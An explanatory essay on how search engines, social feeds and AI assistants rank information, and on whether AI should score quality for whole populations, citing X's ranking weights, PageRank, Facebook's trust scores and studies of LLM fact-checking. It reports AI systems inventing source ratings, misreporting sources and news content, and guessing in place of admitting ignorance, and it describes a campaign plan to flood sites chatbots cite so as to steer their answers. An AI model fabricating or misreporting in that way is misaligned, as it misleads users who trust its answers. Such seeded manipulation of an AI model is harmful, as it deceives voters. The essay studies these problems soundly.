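# Should AI Systems Rank Information Quality for Whole Populations?

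## What does it mean to rank information quality for a whole population?

Ranking means putting items in order by a score, and that order strongly influences what people see. Search engines rank web pages, and social media platforms rank posts and videos. AI assistants, the chatbots and search features that answer in their own words, use a few sources and leave out the rest. Newspaper editors and broadcasters used to do most of this selection. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* reports that recommender systems (the software that chooses items for each user) now determine which stories reach a mass audience, and that more than half of Americans get news from social media.

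Most of that software orders items by engagement, meaning how likely people are to click, reply, share or keep watching. Engagement measures what holds attention, but it is a poor guide to what is true. *How Many Followers Would Plato Have?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls it a proxy for "emotional activation" rather than for truth or rigour. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to read, write and judge text, now make it possible to score a post on its content instead. This has led to the proposal that AI systems should rank information by quality for everyone on a platform, or in a country, at once.

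### Why some rule has to choose

People publish far more than anyone can read. X reported about 100 million original posts a day in 2023, not counting replies, according to Social Media Today. Someone who read a post every five seconds for sixteen hours a day would see about one in 8,700 of them. Even a feed limited to accounts the user chose can contain more than they will read. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, a figure the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Long before social media, Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line Jason Burton quotes in another essay for the Institute.

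Showing the newest post first is a ranking rule, though it can seem like a way of not choosing. The online textbook chapter *What Recommendation Algorithms Do* lists it as a simple recommendation algorithm. It favors accounts that post often, since an account that posts fifty times a day takes up fifty times as much of its followers' feeds as one that posts once, whatever either of them says. AI may widen that gap. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports the link in its title, and if people who write with AI also post more, a newest-first feed gives them more space.

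### How a ranker works

A ranker gathers candidates, scores them, and puts them in order. The code that X (2026) published for its main feed, For You, follows this pattern closely. It gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the platform that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Narayanan explains that platforms typically cut the pool to a few hundred candidates at this point because scoring everything would take too long.

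Then comes the score. X's model estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, reporting it and blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The software then makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, before it sorts the candidates and shows the top of the list.

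A company can reverse the order of two posts by changing the weight it gives to replies, even if the posts and their readers stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 6% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.31 and ranks first. If a reply counted 1 instead of 5, post A would score 0.12 and post B 0.07, so post A would rank first.

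Ranking by quality mostly means changing the scoring step. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) uses a credibility score alongside the engagement score and looks for orderings in which neither can improve unless the other gets worse. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tests whether an LLM will reorder a list to suit a social goal that researchers wrote into its prompt. Both methods reorder an existing list, so they can't recover a careful but obscure post that the gathering step missed.

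### Four powers

Ordering, one of several things a curator can do to information, leaves everything in place and changes only how likely people are to come across it. Small changes in that likelihood may still greatly reduce a post's reach. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The model is simple and Narayanan does not rely on the exact numbers, but the drop is sudden. The person who wrote the post may never notice it, because the post is still there and reach varies a lot anyway.

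Labelling attaches a note or highlight to a post without changing the post's rank. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, in which contributors write and rate short corrections. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to the whole internet, with AI doing much of the writing, and highlighting sentences that persuade by misleading. Forethought estimates that an AI-written note would cost very roughly one to ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. One advantage of labelling over demotion is that readers can see a label and reject it if they think it is wrong.

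Removal takes the post away altogether. X's code handles removal separately from scoring, using filters that drop spam and violent posts regardless of their score.

An AI assistant can also answer in its own words. Readers then can't see what ranked second, as they could on a page of search results, and may not realise that a ranking took place. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, argue that AI companies' unseen decisions are reshaping what people learn and get far less attention than foreign propaganda or AI-generated junk. One likely distortion is towards common information. Jackson, Liu and colleagues, in *Large AI Models Have a Prioritization Problem*, point out that models trained to favour prevalent information will under-represent the variety of voices behind it.

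### What "quality" can mean

In an invented example, an anonymous account with a long record of false rumours posts, "The city's own tests last month found lead above the legal limit at three of forty taps in Eastgate." The claim is true, and the mayor is up for re-election.

The post belongs near the top if quality means the accuracy of the claim, but near the bottom if it means the reliability of the source, because this account is usually wrong. Usefulness varies by reader, since the post is very useful to a family with a baby in Eastgate and useless to someone in another country. Approval across groups is low because the mayor's opponents love the post and the mayor's supporters consider it a smear.

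Now suppose the water company, which is normally trustworthy, incorrectly replies that all the water in Eastgate is safe to drink. Both supporters and opponents are relieved and rate the reply well. A ranker that scores statements by their source, or by agreement between the two camps, will put this reply above the true statement.

Every ranker relies on quality signals, measurements that stand in for quality itself, and each signal fails in its own way. Burton doubts that anyone can score accuracy post by post in many of the cases that matter, such as a forecast or an estimate of how many people have a disease when tests are scarce. Forethought proposes tracking speakers instead, by checking their past claims, predictions and promises and adding up the results by topic. That works better for people who talk a lot about checkable things than for a first-time witness. Editors often mean something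 else by quality. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, worked from four criteria that senior editors at European public broadcasters had drawn up: in-depth analysis, attention to under-reported communities, relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to shared problems. These come closest to usefulness as an editor sees it. None of them is accuracy, though the definition of in-depth analysis requires facts.

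### Four proposals

**Central quality scoring by AI.** Elon Musk, who owns X, has promised that Grok, the LLM built by his company xAI, will read all of the roughly 100 million posts a day and recommend them on their intrinsic quality rather than their authors' follower counts. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Says Grok AI to Scan Every Post on X* quotes him as saying this is "not a job humans could ever do". Mel and Noir, who work for the European Broadcasting Union, also argue from scale, since their member broadcasters take in about two thousand new stories a day and editors can't rate them all. The writer Dan Williams calls LLMs a "technocratising" force, a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to his March 2026 essay on AI and public opinion. The idea, which Roper (2026) takes up in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, is that social media gave influence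 to everyone and LLMs shift some of it back towards expert opinion. People who think experts are right more often than crowds will see that as an advantage. Musk has yet to fulfil his promise, as the code that X published in May 2026 runs on a model derived from Grok but still uses predicted engagement as the main score.

**Ranking by cross-group agreement.** In the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), Aviv Ovadya argues for putting first the items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Ovadya observes that attention turns into money and power, so a dominant platform's ranking shapes the incentives of politicians, journalists and entertainers. Engagement-based ranking rewards them for dividing people, while bridging-based ranking would reward them for bringing people together. The method's main appeal is that nobody at the company has to rule on what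 is true. Its drawback, as the Eastgate example shows, is that two camps can agree on something false. Experiments are needed to find out how the method performs on a whole feed.

**Rankers that users choose.** The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is probably the best-known advocate of middleware, which is third-party ranking software that a user selects instead of the platform's own. A newspaper, a church or a university could each offer one. His strongest argument is that a handful of companies can decide which political speech reaches an entire electorate, and that spreading this power across many rankers takes it away from them without giving it to a government. Ovadya objects that choice alone changes little, since rankers that compete for users may keep rewarding people who divide. It also matters who supplies the options. Musk has said that X users will be able to adjust their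 feeds by asking Grok, which is convenient but leaves the ranker in the hands of the platform's owner.

One option is not to rank by quality at all. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research, told a US Senate committee in 2021 that she favoured ordering posts by time, with a little demotion of spam, because she thought computers should not decide what people focus on. Any user can also check that posts are in time order, and the rule gives a platform's owner or a government minister much less to tamper with. Burton gives a reason to sympathise with this proposal when he calls present-day algorithmic amplification "inherently paternalistic", since a platform's engineers define what counts as relevant for everybody else. But somebody still has to decide what counts as spam, and the rest of the feed goes to whoever posts most.

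### What "whole population" adds

A magazine editor also ranks information, but few people worry about it because readers chose the magazine and can buy another. A ranker for a whole population starts from a default that most people never chose. X lets users make Following, the feed of accounts they have chosen, their default view, but Social Media Today reports that the app occasionally switches them back to For You. X does not publish how many people use this option, so outsiders can't tell how much it matters. Instagram and TikTok offer no such default, according to the same Social Media Today article. An AI assistant's answer has no obvious newest-first alternative.

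Leaving the For You feed also protects a person less than it seems to. Someone who reads only the Following feed still sees posts that people wrote to do well in For You, and still votes in the same elections as everyone who kept using it.

If a hundred newspapers each misjudge five stories in a hundred, and they err independently, they mostly misjudge different stories, so a reader misled by one paper can learn of the error from another. A single ranker with the same error rate misjudges the same five stories for everyone.

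Worse, the crowd may stop being able to correct the AI's mistakes. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who judge a news story one after another. Each person has a private impression of the story, sees the same AI verdict on it, and sees what earlier people decided. Evidence that is right with probability p is given a weight equal to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the weights are about 0.41 and 1.39, so one AI verdict outweighs three private impressions. A rational first reader therefore follows the AI, whatever she privately thinks. The second reader learns nothing new from her judgment, so he follows the AI too, as does everyone after him. On the one story in five that the AI gets wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, and to an outsider it looks as if thousands of people independently agree.

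When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, the average participant gave the AI less weight than her own impression, but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. A minority followed the AI immediately. In the simulations, showing different AI signals to different users kept the crowd informative more reliably than calling in expert review.

That remedy needs AI systems that make different mistakes, but systems from different companies may still make the same ones. In *Polarization by Default*, Barrie, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find which biases in selecting posts all three share. Users who switched from one ranker to another would still encounter any shared bias.

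## How do search engines, social feeds and AI assistants rank information now?

Search engines were ranking information for whole populations long before software could understand much of a web page. Google reported in March 2025 that people make more than five trillion Google searches a year. The oldest part of its ranking method uses links between pages, on the theory that people link to pages they find worthwhile.

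### Search

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, set out the method in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). A page's score, called its PageRank, depends on the scores of the pages that link to it:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C is the number of outgoing links on each of those pages, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set at 0.85. A page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links adds 0.85 × 6/3 = 1.7 to the score of each page it links to. A page that nobody links to has the minimum score of 0.15. If it has one outgoing link, that link adds only about 0.13, so one link from the first page adds about as much as thirteen links from pages like the second. Because every score depends on other scores, the software repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

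A page's PageRank is the same whatever the searcher types, so a search engine also needs a measure of relevance. Early search engines mostly matched the words in the query to the words on the page. In 2019 Google added BERT, a language model that interprets each word in a query in relation to the others. Google's example was a search about whether a Brazilian traveller to the US needs a visa. The older software had ignored the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil.

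Google also uses clicks to rank search results. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in the US government's antitrust case in 2023 that a system called Navboost draws on thirteen months of searchers' clicks. Search ranking therefore depends partly on engagement, though a click from someone looking for an answer is probably better evidence of usefulness than a click from someone scrolling.

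Google can't tell from any of this whether a change to its software has improved the results, so it pays people to judge them. It uses more than 10,000 raters around the world, who all work from the same public guidelines. The September 2025 edition runs to 182 pages, according to Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026).

Raters give each page two scores, as Shepard (2024) explains in *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*. One of them, Page Quality, runs from Lowest to Highest. To set it, raters work out what the page is for, whether it could harm anyone, and how much effort and originality went into it. They also look up what independent sources say about the site and the author. The guidelines group the main criteria as experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, with trust the most important, since a fraudster may be an expert. Standards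 are higher for topics that could damage someone's health, finances or safety. Google (2025) also tells raters to give the Lowest score to pages that consist almost entirely of AI-generated text with little effort or originality, though it doesn't treat using AI as a fault in itself.

The other score, Needs Met, depends on the query and on the person searching. A very good history of leaded petrol doesn't help someone who wants to know if their tap water is safe. Google (2024) includes a chapter on English-language results for people in places where English is not the main language, because an excellent page is little use to someone who can't read it.

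Page Quality comes closest to measuring the reliability of the source. Raters look for claims that contradict expert consensus, but they can't investigate every claim on a page. In the Eastgate example, they would probably rate the water company above the anonymous account.

Google uses the ratings to test proposed changes to its software. Raters compare the results with and without a change, often side by side. Google has reported making more than 4,800 changes to Search in a single year. A rater who gives a page the Lowest score doesn't move that page down, and Google (2023) states that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". However, Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 opinion in the antitrust case describes a Google ranking model, RankEmbed, that learned partly from raters' scores. The raters' idea of quality can therefore affect the position of pages that no rater has seen.

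### Feeds

A social feed has no query, so it has to predict what a person wants from their past behavior. The best-documented example is X, which ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted user actions. The company first published ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that important parameters were missing, but a file accompanying the code gave some weights. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet.

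The code that X published in May 2026 also came without its weights. X added them in August, along with the filters for problematic posts, according to Slashdot. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can also download a file showing how the system treated their posts and account. SpaceXAI, which builds Grok, hosts the code on GitHub, where anyone can read it.

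The table applies some of the weights in the public code as of early December 2026 to two invented posts, using invented probabilities. Post A explains how to read a water test. Post B reads, "Name one thing this mayor has done right. I'll wait." The reader and both authors follow each other.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Points for A | Chance for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
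| Like | 0.708 | 8% | 0.057 | 5% | 0.035 |
| Reply | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 4% | 0.800 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 | 0.6% | −0.334 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Total** | | | **0.301** | | **0.494** |

Post B ranks first because of its replies, even though this reader is six times as likely to mark it "not interested". Nothing in the sum depends on whether either post is true or useful.

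The order reverses if the authors are strangers. The weight of 20 for replies includes a bonus of 15 for people who follow each other. The August code gave other replies a weight of 5, at which post A scores 0.151 and post B scores −0.106. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that code, describes several adjustments X then makes. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which lowers post A to 0.113. It converts negative scores to values just above zero, so post B still ranks below every post that started with a positive score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps about 44%.

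The −234 weight for a report multiplies the chance that this particular reader will report the post, so it doesn't mean that one report cancels 330 likes. Reports are so rare that this chance is usually tiny, and the weight has to be large to have much effect on the total.

X also changes the weights often. It raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and early December, from 43.2 to 55.72. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted in 2023 that platforms tend to change their weights often, and that Twitter had updated its published weights once since releasing them. Research on X's feed from August therefore describes a somewhat different ranker from the one people use now.

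X may next focus on reading time. Elon Musk said in October that the company was developing models to better predict how long people look at a post and whether they read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has not explained how much these predictions will affect ranking. Finishing a long post takes more effort than liking it, so it may be a better sign of quality, although people also finish lurid stories that turn out to be false.

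### Facebook's attempts to score news sources

Facebook went further and put a measure of trust into its ranking. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would ask its users which news sources they trusted. BuzzFeed News obtained the survey, which consisted of two questions. The first was whether people recognised a website, and the second was how much they trusted it, on a five-point scale from "entirely" to "not at all". Zuckerberg explained that Facebook would leave out people who didn't know the source:

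Trust = people who trust the source / people who know the source

Suppose 900 people in a sample of 1,000 know a national newspaper and 540 of them trust it, giving it a score of 0.60. If 50 people know a fringe site, nearly all of them fans, and 40 trust it, the site scores 0.80. Facebook saw the problem and said it wanted sources that a broad range of people trusted, including people who didn't read them. But it never published the scores or the full method, so outsiders couldn't check how well it handled such cases. Zuckerberg told journalists that May that the data was already boosting some publishers and suppressing others.

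Facebook had another score, a secret rating of publishers called news ecosystem quality. It drew on signals about the quality of their journalism and normally had only a small effect on the feed. A few days after the November 2020 US election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give the score much more weight, according to *The New York Times*. Large publishers such as CNN, NPR and the *Times* itself became more visible, and highly partisan pages on the right and left became less so. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Facebook called it temporary and had reversed it by mid-December.

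Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in a letter in *Science*, estimated that Facebook's emergency measures around the election cut the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds by at least 24%. Facebook changed several things at once, so the publisher scores don't account for the whole drop. But a platform that already has a quality score can use it to change its ranking within days. One man made the decision to change the feed, and the publishers who lost readers couldn't see or contest their scores.

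Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed Facebook's US news tab in 2024 and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025.

### Language models that read the posts

Facebook scored publishers because no software in 2018 could judge each article well. X and LinkedIn now use language models, which can read the post itself, but neither uses them mainly to decide what is true.

X uses Grok's technology in two different ways. The first is in its main ranker, which X built from the design of Grok-1, an early version of Grok, and credits with doing "all the heavy lifting". The ranker learns from long sequences of what people liked, replied to and shared. In the May code, it looks up sets of numbers that represent users and posts, and uses them to predict what each person will do next. It doesn't judge whether a post is good, as a chatbot might be asked to do. It also scores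 each post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are being ranked.

The second use comes closer to Musk's promise that Grok will read every post. A separate service at X, Grox, uses classifiers to detect spam, categorize posts and look for violations of X's rules. It also transcribes speech in videos, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes fields that the classifiers attach to posts, including a quality score and a "slop" score. The quality score is not in X's published weighted sum or among the later adjustments described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but X could add it with a small change to the code.

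In November 2026, X began to connect the two by having Grok's spam check add labels to posts that push people to reply, share or click. Under a rule in X's public code, a post with the reply label earns no points for predicted replies. Post B would almost certainly get that label, and its score would fall from 0.494 to −0.306. The public code omits the last switch for the rule, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is on. If it is, a language model's judgment of how someone wrote a post can now move the post from the top of a feed to the bottom.

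LinkedIn uses a language model to gather candidate posts for a member's feed from outside their network. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn engineers trained Meta's Llama 3 to turn text about a member and the text of a post into two lists of numbers. The closer the lists, the better the match. The system picks 2,000 candidates this way from hundreds of millions of posts in a few milliseconds. A post can therefore reach people interested in its subject even if hardly anyone has reacted to it yet, which is harder to achieve with a system that only counts reactions.

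LinkedIn has also tested a language model for the ranking itself. *360Brew* (2025) presents a 150-billion-parameter model that uses a written description of a member and their past activity to predict how they will respond to a new item. The model matched or beat LinkedIn's existing systems in offline tests on more than 30 tasks, but it was not yet in use on the site.

In both papers, the model judges a post's relevance, meaning whether a particular member is likely to respond to it. The engineers considered the retrieval system successful because engagement rose. A model that can read a post can detect false statistics in it, but judging relevance doesn't require the model to rank the post lower if members respond anyway.

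Moving the judgment into a model also makes it harder to inspect. Wiedemann argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code openly showed some of the company's preferences, whereas any bias now sits inside the trained model. In May, X released a small trained version so that people could run the system themselves. Anyone can use the published weights to check the arithmetic in the table above, but not the probabilities, which come from the full model and each reader's history.

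### AI assistants

An AI assistant that looks things up starts from a search engine's ranking and adds several choices. Suppose a parent asks whether the tap water in Eastgate is safe for a baby. The assistant writes search queries, perhaps one for local test results and another for the legal limit on lead. Google calls this "query fan-out" and uses it in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results, and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. A search index returns a list of pages for each query. The software picks out passages that seem relevant, and the language model uses them to write an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

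The assistant might write, "The water company says the supply is safe, although some tests have found lead." That sentence ranks the company's claim above the test results. Swapping the two halves would give a different impression of the same sources. The parent also can't tell whether the assistant found the city's own figures and left them out.

Some of the selection happens before anyone asks a question. Google's AI Overviews link only to pages that are in its search index and eligible to appear with a preview. OpenAI tells publishers not to block its search crawler if they want to appear in ChatGPT's search answers. If a newspaper blocks AI companies, for instance because it wants them to pay, their assistants may draw instead on less careful sites that let them in. None of the big assistant companies has published anything like X's table of weights.

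AI summaries link to their sources, but few people click the links. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary, and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. Assistants sometimes misreport their sources, and most readers are unlikely to notice because they don't open the links.

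AI summaries and ordinary search results linked to similar sources. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common in both, together making up 15% of the links in AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results. The biggest change was how rarely people went on to read the sources.

Many people now get AI-generated answers in search without having chosen to. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users. In a Reuters Institute survey of six countries that June, 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. The institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 markets, found that far fewer people used a chatbot for news each week, 7% overall and 15% of those under 25. By comparison, 36% used Facebook for news each week, 30% used YouTube and 12% used X. The AI figures are more than a year old,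 and use has probably grown since.

Some people now try to influence what AI assistants say. Radcliffe (2026), in *The SOJC AI Notebook*, cites a survey in which 55% of public relations professionals said they measure their visibility in AI models, up from 28% a year earlier. He also describes a Reuters report that candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections paid consultants to shape what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini said about them. A strategy proposed for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, involved creating hundreds of policy pages and citations across websites that chatbots often cite. His campaign would then track the chatbots' answers to political questions and keep changing the content until those answers reflected his platform.

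## How well can AI systems judge the quality of a claim or a source?

AI systems can judge information by rating its source, which requires knowing the source's record, or by checking the claim itself, which requires evidence about whether it is true. The two judgments can disagree, as in the Eastgate example, where the usually unreliable account was right. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly by comparing their answers with those of journalists and professional fact-checkers.

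### Rating sources

NewsGuard pays journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 for reliability, and Media Bias/Fact Check publishes similar ratings. To test a language model, researchers ask it to rate the same sites and see how closely its ratings match those of the two organisations.

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer compared experts' ratings of news outlets with those of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The average rank correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' was 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model and the experts would put two randomly chosen outlets in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average correlation between models was 0.79, so two models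 would agree about 80% of the time. The models therefore seem to differ from the experts in similar ways, and a second model asked to check the first would miss many of its mistakes.

All nine models showed a liberal bias when they rated American outlets, and telling a model to answer as a partisan tilted its ratings strongly toward that side. Larger models often declined to rate outlets they had too little information about, while smaller ones were more likely to make up a rating. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 could label a site's politics from its web address alone, also warns that obscure outlets may be harder to judge. Declining to rate an outlet is better than making up a rating, but a ranking system still has to place the outlet somewhere. A low default score pushes new local newspapers down the ranking, while a neutral one lets an outlet with a bad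 rating escape it by registering a new web address.

A model can also match the experts' scores without evaluating sources the way they do. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with both rating organisations and found that the models associate credibility with particular features of language. A dishonest site can copy a good newspaper's language much more easily than it can build a good record. According to *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), models that read both images and text have learned a credibility rating for each news brand that affects their judgments. Putting a trusted outlet's name on a false story may therefore raise its score. That paper covers only eight outlets and uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as its standard. Critics dispute those ratings, which centre on the English-speaking world, so even perfect agreement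 with them would show only that a model shares one organisation's view.

An AI system that can identify reliable outlets won't necessarily use them. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, shortly before a referendum on reopening membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles by expert writers and once from the open web. Five social science students, paid per review, then examined 449 of the answers.

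The students flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. They objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces, although the prompt had told the model to avoid both. Listing trusted sites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to only 21%.

Readers would have had trouble telling which web answers had a flagged source. Those answers scored slightly lower than the others on readability, relevance to the question and freedom from invented facts, but the gaps were small enough to be chance. The students' overall verdicts differed more, with 47% of the flagged answers considered publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest. But the flags are individual opinions, and two students independently flagged a source in only six answers.

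The archive had the opposite weakness. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and the students judged that only 49% of the answers based on it addressed the question, compared with 92% of the web answers. When the archive lacked the material, the model's output usually stated this. When the model answered, the students rated 87% of its archive answers publishable, versus 72% of its web answers. Limiting a ranker to vetted sources will involve the same trade-off between reliability and coverage, especially for recent events.

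The political lean of an AI system's sources can change with small details of the software. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that models with web search cited sources whose audiences leaned strongly liberal. The Icelandic service's sources had audiences to the right of the population, and it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. When the same Gemini model answered the same questions a few days apart, with a nearly identical prompt that required citations in a fixed format, the lean disappeared and the model cited RÚV 50 times. An audit of a model may therefore reveal little about a product that a company builds on it.

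### Checking claims

X users have created an unusually large public record of AI fact-checking by replying to posts with "@grok is this true?". *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a similar bot from the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

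Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly did better than the bot on X. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites later figures in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts across 188 posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). This may mean that Grok-3 was good at the job, or that the posts were too difficult for anyone to judge reliably.

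Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated in 2025, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. When Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to check 600 of Grok's verdicts from January and February 2026, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. Agreement was probably higher partly because this comparison left out joking requests and claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve. If models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement between them is also weak evidence of accuracy. Readers had little to check in Grok's answers, since only 30% of those in the wider sample named a source or included a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

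Models judge claims much better when they have a human fact-check to work from. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on its six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses claims that deserve a label or gives the label to claims that don't. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 without outside information. Reasoning modes hardly helped, and web search helped moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were on the web. When the researchers supplied summaries of those articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

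But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to pick the right summary and copy the label. The low scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because confusing two neighbouring labels counts as a complete miss. An earlier team got nearly 70% accuracy from the much older GPT-3 by reducing the scale to true and false.

AI assistants can also misreport good journalism. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. They reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, as DW (2025) reports. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The sourcing was seriously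 wrong or missing in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

The broadcasters have a stake in this result because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. The assistants also now run on newer models than the ones tested. The EBU and BBC saw improvement since an earlier BBC study but caution against comparing the two directly. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis recently found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews still failed to support about one in nine claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

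An AI system that admits ignorance will make fewer such mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In October 2026, the guessing rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier OpenAI models had guessed even more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, on an older set of questions.

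The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that guesses often may score lower than another model even if it knows more. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. A student might prefer Opus because it gets more answers right, but a platform that demotes posts that a model considers false should probably prefer Carbon because it is wrong less often, and leave a post's score unchanged when the model doesn't know.

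### Ten million posts

Suppose 1% of 10 million posts are seriously misleading. An AI checker that correctly classifies 95% of misleading posts and 95% of sound ones will flag 95,000 of the 100,000 misleading posts. It will also wrongly flag 495,000 of the 9.9 million sound ones.

Share of flags that are right = correct flags / (correct flags + wrong flags) = 95,000 / 590,000 ≈ 16%

The table shows the results for a checker that clears 99.9% of sound posts, and then for the same checker when misleading posts are rarer. In every row, the checker catches 95% of misleading posts.

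| Misleading posts | Sound posts cleared | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95,000 | 495,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |

X handles about ten times as many posts every day, so even the better checker would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them a day. A checker is most likely to wrongly flag true posts that look like false ones, such as a surprising claim about lead from an account with a bad record.

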